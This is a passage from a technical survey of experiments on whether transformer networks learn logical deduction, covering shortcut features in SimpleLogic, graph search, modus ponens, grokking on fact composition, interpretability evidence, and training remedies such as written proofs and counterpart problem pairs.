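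| Network and training data | Original formulas | Mirrored formulas | Balanced formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, original | 94.5% | 56.6% | 71.2% |
| Transformer with tree positions, original | 93.7% | 68.5% | 81.2% |
| Standard transformer, balanced | 94.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

The transformer with tree positions receives each symbol's place in the formula's structure instead of its place in the text. This reduced the damage, but only balancing removed it. A formula and its mirror image have the same solutions, so the lean cannot have been a clue to the answer, as the number of rules is in SimpleLogic. The network had probably learned a way of processing formulas that worked only for the familiar shape.

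The bias also distorted a test on longer formulas, of up to 50 symbols. The network trained on the original data scored 73.7%, while the one trained on balanced data scored 67.9%. The long formulas also leaned to the right, so the bias raised the first network's score.

Langedijk and colleagues then replaced the transformer encoder with other kinds of network, all trained on balanced data. A graph network passes information along the structure of the formula, and an LSTM processes the symbols one after another.

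| Encoder | Familiar lengths | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| Transformer with tree positions | 91.0% | 77.4% |
| Graph network | 87.0% | 72.3% |
| LSTM | 89.7% | 74.7% |

The standard transformer performed best on formulas of familiar lengths but worst on longer ones, so choosing an architecture by in-distribution performance would have meant choosing the worst one for longer formulas.

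Coverage of the training data matters in graph search too. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to take a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and output the next vertex on a path from start to goal. This is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof in which each rule has a single condition. The network had six layers with one attention head each and a hidden dimension of 16, and it trained on 883 million freshly generated examples with up to 41 vertices. The difficulty of an example depends on its lookahead, the number of steps the network must search before it can tell which branch leads to the goal.

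In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in its training data, such as five. A network trained on star-shaped graphs, where several chains lead out from the start, did reasonably well on other graphs with large lookaheads but worse on the ordinary random ones. Saparov and colleagues designed a balanced distribution in which all lookaheads up to 20 are equally common and simple heuristics do not help. A network trained on it performed almost perfectly on all three kinds of graph. The balanced distribution changes both how common hard examples are and how useful heuristics are, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more. Training on rules in English instead of symbols gave similar results.

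In the tree experiments of Maltoni and Ferrara, a network learned to write whole paths but not to answer whether a path existed. The networks of Saparov and colleagues learned to search even though they were trained to output only the first step, which gave them one target per graph. A network can therefore learn to search without the easier targets later in a path, at least when training includes many easy graphs and thousands of times more examples than Maltoni and Ferrara used.

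### New symbols, combinations and sizes

*A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* (Pirozelli and Cozman, 2025) reduces the task almost entirely to chaining rules. Modus ponens is the inference from "p" and "p implies q" to "q". Each problem consists of an initial letter, several two-letter rules and a final letter. The label depends only on how many rules can be applied in turn from the initial letter. In the two-step version, it is "true" if two can be applied and "false" if only one can. One true problem starts with c and contains the rules c → v and v → s, along with four others. The final letter never follows from the initial one, because the chain has gaps in both true and false problems.

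This design avoids the flaw in Maltoni and Ferrara's earlier generator, since every two-step problem has six rules and nine different letters. Pirozelli and Cozman trained BERT-style networks from scratch on 900,000 problems. Of those with two to six layers, 97% exceeded 99% accuracy on new problems. Memorising whole problems could not have achieved this, because the formula in the paper allows for about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ of them. (The paper states 1.13 × 10¹², which leaves out the order of the rules and the choice of label.)

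On the three-step version, the networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly but failed on new ones, even after as many as 10,000 epochs. Maltoni and Ferrara's answer-only network failed in much the same way on chains of five. Pirozelli and Cozman suggest that the networks recognise stored combinations of rules instead of applying the rules in turn. By their count, a network would need to store at least 422,500 combinations for two steps and 274 million for three. This explanation is consistent with the failure, but so is Abbe and colleagues' theory, in which each further step makes the label depend on more tokens at once.

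In another test, Pirozelli and Cozman left the letter p out of the training data and used only problems containing p for validation. The best of five networks reached 93%. They take this as a failure to generalise fully, but the test is too easy to show much. To solve a two-step problem, a network only has to find the initial letter among the conditions of the rules and check whether the conclusion of that rule is the condition of another. p is equally likely to be any of the nine letters, and it interferes only if it is one of the two that need matching. A network that guessed in those cases and answered the rest correctly would score 7/9 + 1/9 ≈ 89%. A score below 100% is not strong evidence against a general method either, because training never adjusted the network's vector for p.

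The negation tests of Langedijk and colleagues are more informative. They trained networks without certain combinations, such as "not" applied directly to "or", and replaced the affected formulas with equivalent ones that had the same possible answers. The transformers still did well when "not b" was missing from training but "not" appeared with other variables. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the missing combination was "not" with "and", "or" or "exclusive or". None of the four architectures could solve "not (a or b)" when that combination was missing from training. One transformer incorrectly answered "a true, b false". The networks had apparently learned negation separately for each operator.

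Even when Saparov and colleagues trained networks on their balanced distribution, the task became harder for the networks to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. Training the networks to write out intermediate search steps made learning easier but did not remove the problem on larger graphs.

### Guesswork, partial algorithms and capacity

To make the drops in accuracy easier to compare, the last column gives the share of each network's advantage over guessing that remained after the change, assuming guessing works equally well on both tests.

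| Change | Before | After | Guessing | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From planted to random contradictions | 96% | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| From 12 to 50 statements in hard satisfiability problems | 88.5% | 51.8% | 50% | 5% |
| From RuleTaker to harder problems in its style | 97.5% | 57.7% | 50% | 16% |
| From right-leaning to mirrored formulas | 94.5% | 56.6% | 29% | 42% |

The worst loss came from changing how the generator produced contradictions, not from longer proofs or larger problems. This ranking is rough, however, because the sizes of the changes can't be compared on a common scale.

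Lack of capacity can explain a failure only if the same architecture also fails when trained on the new kind of problem. The standard transformer solved mirrored formulas after training on balanced data, and Saparov and colleagues' network handled large lookaheads after training on the balanced graphs. RoBERTa scored 86% on random syllogisms after training on them. These networks had the capacity for the new problems but had not learned to solve them from the original data. No such control exists for three-step modus ponens or for satisfiability with 50 statements, so either capacity or training could explain those failures.

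Accuracy alone rarely distinguishes a statistical guess from a partial algorithm. The peak at chain length five could come from a search that works only for chains of about that length, or from surface features typical of problems that contain them. Schlegel and colleagues' separate scores for consistent and inconsistent sets are more informative. A search that misses some chains would never find a contradiction in a consistent set, yet RoBERTa labelled 22% of such sets inconsistent after training on mostly short proofs and 40% after training on long ones. It must therefore have guessed at least some of the time, though perhaps only when a search found nothing.

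## Learning curves and the inside of trained networks

Maltoni and Ferrara's answer-only network memorised its training examples, but longer training might have led to grokking, a late jump in accuracy on new examples. On tasks where grokking happens, networks memorise first and generalise later. Whether a network goes on to generalise depends on the task and the mix of training examples, and analysing its layers can partly explain why.

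### Grokking on two-step questions

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer decoder from scratch to combine pairs of facts. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", for example, it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". The general rule is

(h, r₁, b) ∧ (b, r₂, t) → (h, r₁, r₂, t),

where h, b and t are entities (Barack, Michelle, 1964) and r₁ and r₂ are relations. The network outputs only t and never writes the middle entity b. Unlike the rules in SimpleLogic, the facts are not in the prompt, so the network has to store them in its parameters during training.

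The actual data consisted of meaningless symbols. It covered 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and all 40,000 facts appeared in training. Wang and colleagues used 95% of the facts to build two-step training questions. The other 5%, here called isolated facts, appeared in training only on their own. The main experiment used 7.2 two-step training questions for every non-isolated fact, about 274,000 in total.

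The network fitted more than 99% of its training examples after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new questions built from non-isolated facts had never exceeded 9.2%, and it became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Given the batch size, the network took roughly 23 epochs to fit the data and 1,100 to generalise. Pirozelli and Cozman trained on three-step modus ponens for up to 10,000 epochs without success, so stopping too early is not an obvious explanation for their result, though it remains a possible one for Maltoni and Ferrara's network.

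The delay depended on the ratio of two-step questions to facts. With a ratio of 18, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it finished fitting the training set. (By a rough count, this ratio puts about 95% of all possible questions into the training data.) Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the delay, measured in epochs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size.

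The paper explains grokking by comparing how much a network must store under two ways of fitting the same data. In the main experiment, a network that memorises has to store 40,000 facts and 274,000 answers, while one that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner. Raising the ratio of answers to facts increases the storage needed for memorising but hardly affects the storage needed for combining. Adding entities at a fixed ratio increases both in the same proportion.

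By this argument, a general method of deduction should also eventually replace memorisation, because the resources it needs do not grow with the number of training problems. But the argument only explains why a network would switch to the general method once that method has begun to form. It doesn't show that the method will begin to form during training, which is the difficulty Abbe and colleagues' theory describes.

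### Questions that stay unsolved

Accuracy on two-step questions made entirely from isolated facts remained at 0% even after 2 million training steps. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same data and an answer-only network of the same design, but tested the two places in a question separately.

| First fact | Second fact | Outcome on new questions |
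|---|---|---|
| Not isolated | Not isolated | Solved some time after memorisation |
| Isolated | Not isolated | Solved later still |
| Not isolated | Isolated | Never solved |
| Isolated | Isolated | Never solved |

The obstacle is therefore the second fact. To confirm this, Ye, Yao and colleagues used some facts only in the first position in training questions, never in the second. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second position and did as well as before on the rest. The more often a fact had appeared second in training, the sooner the network could use it there in new questions. Training without any stand-alone facts only delayed success on questions built from non-isolated facts.

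The late success with isolated first facts appeared when 20% of the facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were. On three-step questions, too, the network could use an isolated fact only in the first position.

### The same tasks with written steps

Pengmei and colleagues compared answer-only training with training on written steps for four tasks, using a 12-layer decoder each time. Comparison asks which of several entities has the highest or lowest value of some attribute, and sorting asks for their order. Intersection asks which entity meets several conditions at once. Composition is the task of Wang and colleagues, with two or three facts to combine. The networks saw the facts about all 1,000 entities, but the training questions that combined facts involved only 90% of the entities. All the test questions were about the remaining 10%. These are the accuracies after up to 200,000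 training steps, with 12.6 combined questions per fact:

| Task | Answer only | Steps and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of three entities | 91% | 96% |
| Sorting three entities | 18% | 92% |
| Sorting four entities | 4% | 83% |
| Composition of two or three facts | 0% | 100% |
| Intersection of two conditions | 0% | 1% |
| Intersection of three conditions | 0% | 7% |

Answer-only training may still be able to teach composition, despite the 0% score here. Every fact in these test questions was isolated, and Wang and colleagues' networks also failed on such questions, although they learned to combine non-isolated facts. With written steps, the network solved composition within 3,000 training steps. This is probably because a network that has written "Michelle" only has to complete a single fact about her, as it did in training.

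Scores for sorting give partial credit for each entity in the right place. Listing the three entities in random order would earn 33% on average, so the answer-only network, which scored 18%, often failed even to name the right entities.

The intersection results show that written steps do not help if the last step is still too hard. In one format, the network always correctly listed the entities that met each of two conditions, but it then named the entity common to both lists in only 1% of cases.

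To compare learning speeds, Pengmei and colleagues fitted each accuracy curve with the function

Acc(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))),

where t is the number of training steps, L the accuracy at which the curve levels off, k its steepness and t₀ the point where it reaches half of L. For finding the highest of three values, t₀ was 12,000 steps with written steps and 65,000 without. With fewer combined questions per fact (3.6 instead of 12.6), the figures were 16,000 and 120,000.

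Written steps clearly sped up learning on this task, but the fits do not establish that they raised the final accuracy. With the larger amount of data, the estimated L is 99% for the answer-only network and 95% for the network with written steps. One answer-only fit has an impossible L of 105%, and another puts t₀ at 280,000 steps, after training had ended, so some of the answer-only networks were evidently still improving when training stopped.

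For part of training, the networks trained on written steps also got the answer right more often than they got both the answer and the steps right. Pengmei and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned a shortcut that bypassed the steps. They may be right, but a network that relies on its steps could produce the same gap. In a comparison, writing a wrong value for one of the lower entities usually leaves the highest entity unchanged. In sorting, partial credit raises the answer score but not the combined score.

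### Ways of looking inside

Accuracy on new examples gives little information about what a network computes. Attention patterns are the easiest internal evidence to collect. They show which positions each position draws on, but not what information moves or whether it affects the output. Maltoni and Ferrara used this kind of evidence when they found no induction heads in their letter-counting network.

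A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as an intermediate conclusion, from the vectors at one place in the network. If it works on new examples, those vectors contain the quantity in a form the probe can read. The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to a vector from an earlier layer, so it needs no training.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs with different answers and copy a vector from one run into the other. If the output changes, the vector had a causal effect. Causal scrubbing is a stricter variant that tests a specific hypothesis. It replaces a component's output with its output on another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, performance should barely drop.

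### How the second look-up forms

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching on 300 training questions at different stages of training. In the finished network, the lower five layers look up the first fact and place the middle entity b at the position of r₁. The upper layers then use b and r₂ to look up the second fact.

The logit lens recovered b at that position even before grokking, but patching the vector there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly as accuracy on new questions rose. So the first look-up was already in place while the network was still answering from memory, and grokking mainly added the second.

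This explains why the network can't use an isolated fact as the second fact in a composition. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact, and they store only the facts that training questions required there. In a comparison task, Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers looked up both facts in parallel, so one copy of each was enough. The network also learned to compare entities using isolated facts, again only after grokking. Sharing parameters between layers improved composition with isolated facts.

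SimpleLogic's rules are in the prompt, where every layer can access them, so a missing copy of a rule cannot explain why networks fail at SimpleLogic. A related problem may still apply, because a trained BERT has to learn each round of chaining in a separate layer.

Ye, Yao and colleagues measured how well the logit lens could read b from layer 5.

| Stage of training | b from a non-isolated fact | b from an isolated fact |
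|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| New questions solved, non-isolated facts only | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Isolated first facts also solved | 99.9% | 99.8% |

During memorisation, b was readable in 92.1% of cases, although the network could answer hardly any new questions. A decoder's positions cannot attend to later ones, so when the network reaches r₁, its input is the same as for the stand-alone fact, whose correct completion is b. Training on single facts teaches the network to represent b at r₁ whether or not a two-step question uses it, so a successful probe is weak evidence of deduction.

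Their own patching test is more demanding and gives better evidence, because it predicts a particular new answer rather than just a change in the output. Suppose one question asks where Barack's wife was born and another asks where Jane's brother works. If the vector from the first question represents Michelle, copying it into the second should make the network answer with Michelle's workplace. This almost never worked during memorisation, but often did once the network could solve new questions.

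The vectors for the same middle entity also became more alike across questions as accuracy rose. But in a larger network with 1.5 billion parameters, they converged well before the network became accurate. A consistent representation of the middle entity may be necessary, but the network must also learn to use it.

### Backward chaining through the layers

The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues outputs its path from the root down, so it must compute the first node after the root before it has output any steps. Suppose the path is A → B → C → D, where A is the root and D is the leaf. The first layer copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, and copies D to the position where the output will appear. The second layer finds the link that ends in D and fetches its parent, C. The third layer fetches B in the same way. Since B is a child of A, the network outputs B.

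Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, copying what came before an earlier token. One layer prepares the links and five others each climb one level of the tree, so the network can climb five levels.

The evidence for this account is good. A probe could recover both ends of each link from the child's position after the first layer, but not before. In causal scrubbing, the researchers swapped a head's output between two trees with the same node at the level the head was supposed to have reached. Performance on paths of up to five links stayed close to 100% of the original.

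For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the main path in the last layers. Patching those positions made no difference at distances up to four links, very little at five, and a clear difference beyond that.

If this is still not enough, the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This guess is often right because, in these data, trees with long paths have few side branches.

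A single network can thus follow an exact algorithm up to a certain depth and rely partly on a guess beyond it. The SimpleLogic networks may do the same, though nobody has shown it. The account of the tree network is also incomplete, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on shuffled links but analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They report only preliminary signs that it handles other orders in a similar way.

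Writing out intermediate steps can replace this depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* describes a one-layer transformer that finds the path from the root of a tree in two written stages, instead of tracing the path internally.

### Choosing the first word of a proof

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, studied a network that writes a short proof. One of their problems has the rules

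K → D, V → E, D ∨ E → A, P → T, T → S,

where ∨ means "or". K and P are true, V is false, and the question is whether A is true. The proof must start with "K is true" and leave out facts it does not need. To write "K", the network already has to find the right chain of rules, read the "or" and check the facts, all without written steps. The smallest network to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three attention heads each and no feed-forward networks.

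Every problem has one chain that ends in an "and" or "or" rule and one plain chain, like the one from P to S. The second layer produces a signal that indicates which chain the question is about. If it is the plain chain, the third layer puts over 90% of its attention on the query position, where a probe could read the correct first letter with more than 97% accuracy. If it is the other chain, the third layer puts less than 5% there and attends mostly to the rules and facts.

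When Hong and colleagues subtracted the signal in problems about the plain chain, the network consistently began the proof for the other chain. Adding it in problems about the "and" or "or" chain moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the query, but the network rarely named the start of the plain chain. The signal therefore controls the third layer's attention but does not supply the answer.

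This shows how a small network can plan a proof before writing it. It is weaker evidence that the network has a general method, because the problems analysed all have the same two-chain layout, and a procedure specialised for that layout could also reach 100%.

### Fixed and shuffled premises

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer decoder on calculations of one to five steps. For example, given "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", the network had to output only the value of c. All results are remainders after division by 23, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

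When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the network reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Patching showed that the effect of the first number moved to later positions in deeper layers, as it would if each layer or two handled one equation. When Lin and colleagues changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect of the change faded after that result. When they stopped each position from attending to anything before the current equation, accuracy collapsed. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network calculated step by step.

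With shuffled equations in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. It depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in 3 − a. These are the results when the test equations were in the order of calculation:

| Variables subtracted | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
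| 4 | – | – | 3% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the network adds all the numbers, using the sign in front of each. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", this gives the correct result, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, whatever the order of the equations. If the second equation is "b=3−a", the sign of every number in a has to be reversed, so the method fails. About a third of the five-step problems subtract no variable, and these account for most of the network's 43% score on five-step problems in this order. On problems with two or more subtracted variables, it did no better than guessing.

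Adding up the numbers gives the right answer for some problems and the wrong answer for others, so it is both a parallel algorithm and a shortcut that fails under transfer. Lin and colleagues also call the step-by-step method a shortcut, because with a fixed order the network never has to search for the equation that defines a variable. This is a loose use of the word, since the method computes and reuses each intermediate result. But a logic problem with shuffled rules does require that kind of search.

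The failure may be specific to the amount of training Lin and colleagues used, which was 25,000 problem templates for each length from two to five steps. They report the same weakness with more data, but Saparov and colleagues' network learned to search graphs from far more examples.

### What a mapping can prove

To claim that a network implements an algorithm is to claim that its internal vectors correspond to the algorithm's variables, such as "the node reached after two steps". If they do, changing a vector should change the output just as changing the corresponding variable would. Researchers call this causal abstraction, and it is a stronger requirement than a successful probe.

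This still leaves open how to map the network to an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. A researcher could then "find" forward chaining in a network that counts rules, because the mapping itself would do the deduction. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

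The problem is less serious for the best evidence from the tree and composition networks. Brinkmann and colleagues exchanged the outputs of whole attention heads, and Ye, Yao and colleagues copied whole vectors from one question to another. Neither test involved training a mapping that could itself have computed the result. The problem is more serious for evidence that rests on probes alone, including probes of deeper networks trained on SimpleLogic, particularly if the probe is nonlinear.

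## Changing the training data or the training target

Researchers have tried two ways to stop networks from relying on statistical features in SimpleLogic. One is to change the training data, which should work if the network relies on these features because the data contains them. The other is to change the training target, which is needed if a bare "true" or "false" gives the network too little to learn from. They measure success by transfer between RP problems, whose randomly drawn rules determine the answer, and LP problems, for which the generator chooses the answer first and then fits the rules to it.

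### Whole proofs and single steps

Enström and colleagues added proofs to the SimpleLogic problems and trained two systems on them. Both use BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder about the size of BERT-base. In WP-BART (for "whole proof"), the network reads the problem and writes a complete proof that ends in "true" or "false". In SIP-BART ("symbolic iterative proof"), it writes only the next rule to apply. An ordinary program then adds the rule's conclusion to the facts if the rule's conditions hold, and returns the problem to the network either way. The loop ends when the network outputs "true" or "false" instead of a rule.

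These are the accuracies over all depths from 0 to 6, with the answer-only BERT for comparison:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, answer only | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| RP | LP | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| LP | LP | 98.6% | 93.9% | 99.98% |
| LP | RP | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

Only SIP-BART transfers, but WP-BART is a poor test of whether whole proofs prevent shortcuts, because it never learned the task properly. After training on RP, it scored 84.3% on new RP problems of depth 0, where a provable query is one of the listed facts. Enström and colleagues suggest that the proofs for unprovable queries, which record a failed search, may have been hard to learn. They also note that SIP-BART had more training examples, since cutting the proofs into steps produced nearly 4 million.

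The paper reports WP-BART's results separately for provable and unprovable queries. The LP-trained network almost never called an unprovable RP query "true". It recognised all the provable queries at depth 1, but only 74% at depth 2, 35% at depth 3 and 3% at depth 6. Enström and colleagues say the network had learned a shortcut, answering "false" to deep problems because more of their queries are unprovable. A search that stops early and treats everything unproved as false would make the same errors. Either way, the network's 76.5% accuracy at depth 6 is no sign of skill, because about 76% of the queries there are unprovable.

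The RP-trained network erred in the opposite direction. On LP it missed only 6% of the provable queries but answered "true" to 43% of the unprovable ones. Stopping a valid search early cannot explain these wrong "true" answers, because such a search never finds a proof that does not exist. Training on the version of RP with a balanced number of rules reduced the 43% to 27%, which suggests that some of the wrong answers came from relying on the number of rules.

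SIP-BART avoids these errors by giving the network a much easier task. In each round, the network only has to find a rule whose conditions are all among the current facts, and the total number of rules gives little information about which rule that is. The program keeps track of what has followed so far. The program's checks mattered less than this tracking, because in every test more than 99% of the proofs contained no faulty step. The experiments do not show whether BART could have managed without the program's tracking if it had trained on single steps and kept its own list of conclusions.

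The remaining errors fall into four types:

| Error | Highest share of proofs in any test | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Names a rule that is not in the problem | 0.87% | Omits a condition, or writes a synonym such as "courageous" for "fearless" |
| Names a rule whose conditions do not hold | 0.02% | Mistakes the conclusion of a rule next to the list of facts for a fact |
| Answers "false" too early | 0.02% | Overlooks the last applicable rule |
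| Answers "true" too early | 0.01% | Has proved a synonym of the query, such as "adorable" for "cute" |

The confusion of synonyms comes from pretraining on ordinary English, where "adorable" and "cute" are nearly interchangeable, although they are unrelated symbols in SimpleLogic. Enström and colleagues suggest training from scratch on a restricted vocabulary, which would remove these errors but also the ability to follow instructions in normal language.

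### Pairs with opposite answers

SIP-BART no longer gives direct answers. Vompa and Tammet kept direct answers and tried to find out what training makes them reliable. They trained small decoders from scratch on RP problems with up to 30 statements and a depth of up to 6, then tested them on LP. They changed the data in two ways.

One change is to how depth is measured. For an unprovable query, depth depends on whether one counts back from the query or forwards from the facts. Zhang and colleagues balanced their data by the backward count. In random problems, this leaves most unprovable queries with few forward rounds, so the number of rounds becomes a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet count forwards for all queries and include 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and label. They do not report the effect of this change alone. Because they count differently, their scores at a given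 depth are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

The other change gives every training problem a counterpart with nearly the same surface features and the opposite answer, which makes the two an approximate minimal pair. The procedure, called r2, works differently in each direction:

1. To make an unprovable query provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule that concludes the query.
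2. To make a provable query unprovable, it deletes rules or facts one by one until no proof is left, each time choosing the deletion that keeps the remaining problem deepest. It usually replaces a deleted rule with one that has the same conclusion but does not restore the proof.

In the earlier example with the facts A and B, replacing D → E with G → E makes the query E unprovable, because nothing proves G. The number of rules, their lengths and the number of rules that conclude E stay the same. Most RP problems need more than one such replacement, because they contain several proofs of the query.

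The effect shows in the correlation between each feature and the label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Feature | Original RP problems | Counterparts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

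Each counterpart has about as many rules as its original but the opposite label, so the correlation between rule count and label is reversed in the counterparts and nearly cancels across the combined data. All ten features that Vompa and Tammet measured became less informative at once. Generating the counterparts for all 15 epochs took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed 20 hours on 40 cores to balance the number of rules alone. Building pairs therefore avoids much of the computation that made joint balancing look infeasible.

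Adding counterparts to the dataset does not remove every clue to the answer. The strongest remaining clue is the number of rules that conclude the query, which is related to the node-degree shortcut that Abbe and colleagues found. Vompa and Tammet also warn that a network might learn to tell originals from counterparts, then use the old correlation for the originals and its reverse for the counterparts. A correlation near zero over the whole set would not reveal this.

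### Direct answers trained beside written steps

The standard network in these experiments has eight layers, about 2.2 million parameters and no feed-forward networks. Every token has a label marking it as a fact, condition, conclusion or query, so the network doesn't have to do most of the parsing.

In an ordinary decoder, no position can attend to later ones. If the rule D → E comes before B ∧ C → D in the text, the model's representation of D → E cannot reflect that the later rule proves D. Vompa and Tammet removed this restriction within the problem, so all its positions can attend to one another, as in BERT. They call this a bidirectional prefix mask.

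They also changed the target. Their "corrective objective" trains the network both to answer directly and to write a proof for the same problem. Both outputs are in one training sequence, but a mask prevents either from attending to the other, so the network cannot copy the direct answer from the proof. The proof can influence the direct answer only through their shared parameters. At test time, the network answers without writing any steps. Training on direct answers and proofs as separate examples worked almost as well as combining them. With r2 and the two-way mask in place, separate examples gave 85.3% on LP, against 85.7% for the combined format and 65.6% for direct answers alone.

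To measure the contribution of each part, Vompa and Tammet trained networks on RP with all 16 combinations of r2, the two-way mask, the corrective objective and feed-forward networks. These are the average effects on direct answers to LP problems of up to depth 6:

| Addition | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Corrective objective | +18.9 |
| Two-way mask | +8.4 |
| r2, with the corrective objective | +7.1 |
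| r2, without the corrective objective | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward networks | −2.4 |

The effects varied a good deal between combinations, and the loss from feed-forward networks is within the noise. The accuracies of the eight combinations without feed-forward networks explain why r2 helps only in company:

| Two-way mask | r2 | Answer only, RP | Answer only, LP | Corrective, RP | Corrective, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
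| No | No | 87.9% | 56.8% | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| No | Yes | 55.7% | 58.2% | 93.0% | 77.7% |
| Yes | No | 89.2% | 56.8% | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 83.3% | 65.6% | 98.4% | 85.7% |

With none of the changes, the network does fairly well on RP but hardly beats guessing on LP. Zhang and colleagues found the same failure in BERT, but it is worse here, as one might expect from a network a fiftieth of the size and without pretraining. Adding r2 alone lowers accuracy on RP to 55.7%. With most of the easy clues gone, answer-only training has almost nothing to start from, much as the theory of Abbe and colleagues would suggest. Including proofs in the training target provides another starting point, and r2 then improves transfer without lowering accuracy on RP.

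Answer-only training can work without the clues. It reached 83.3% on RP with r2 and the two-way mask, but this success was fragile, since adding feed-forward networks to that combination lowered the score to 53.6%.

Because r2 doubles the amount of data, Vompa and Tammet also compared training sets with equal numbers of problems, using networks with the mask and the corrective objective. Replacing half the originals with counterparts of the other half raised accuracy on LP from 76.9% to 85.1%, averaged over three runs. The benefit of r2 therefore does not seem to come from the extra data. The size of the gain is uncertain because its standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points.

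Training usually includes weight decay, but standard practice exempts the normalisation parameters, which rescale the vectors between layers. When Vompa and Tammet followed that practice, networks with all three improvements stayed at about 50% on RP, even when they wrote out the steps. With weight decay on all parameters, the same networks scored at least 97%. A single training setting can make a learnable task look unlearnable, so failures elsewhere, such as that of Maltoni and Ferrara's answer-only network, could have an equally mundane cause.

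### More layers

Vompa and Tammet used all three changes to train networks with up to 128 layers. For LP problems with up to 30 statements, the table compares each network's direct answers with those it gives after writing out the steps. The training problems were no deeper than 6.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | With steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | With steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
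| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Within the trained depths, the gap between direct answers and written steps shrinks from 11.7 points to zero. Vompa and Tammet consider it closed when direct answers stay within one percentage point at every depth, which takes 48 layers on LP and 16 on RP. On deeper LP problems, the gap narrows from 24.4 points to 5.1. On RP problems beyond the trained range, however, with depths of 7 to 12 and up to 60 statements, the 128-layer network scored higher with direct answers (88.9%) than with written steps (81.0%), perhaps because a long proof gives it more chances to make a mistake.

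Adding attention heads or training for longer had much less effect. Raising the number of heads per layer from 4 to as many as 16 never brought direct-answer accuracy on LP above 93.0%, and training the eight-layer network for four times as many epochs gave 87.2%.

These results don't show that answer-only training works, because the networks were trained with a written proof for every problem. When Vompa and Tammet removed the proofs but kept r2 and the mask, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6% on LP, so additional layers didn't help without the proofs. The deep networks do show that suitable parameters exist and that training can find them. A transformer can give almost perfect direct answers up to depth 6, and its method carries over to problems from another generator. Deng and colleagues' multiplication model was also trained with steps and tested without them.

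It is less clear how the networks reach their answers. The hand-built BERT needs only eight layers for depth 6, so 48 layers are far more than forward chaining requires. Vompa and Tammet tried to find the layer at which an eight-layer network reaches its answer by rotating each layer's vectors to match those of the last layer, then applying the network's own output weights. When every rule had a single condition, most answers became readable after a number of layers close to the logarithm of the depth, as in doubling. With three conditions per rule, this number was close to the depth itself, as in forward chaining. The network may combine the two methods.

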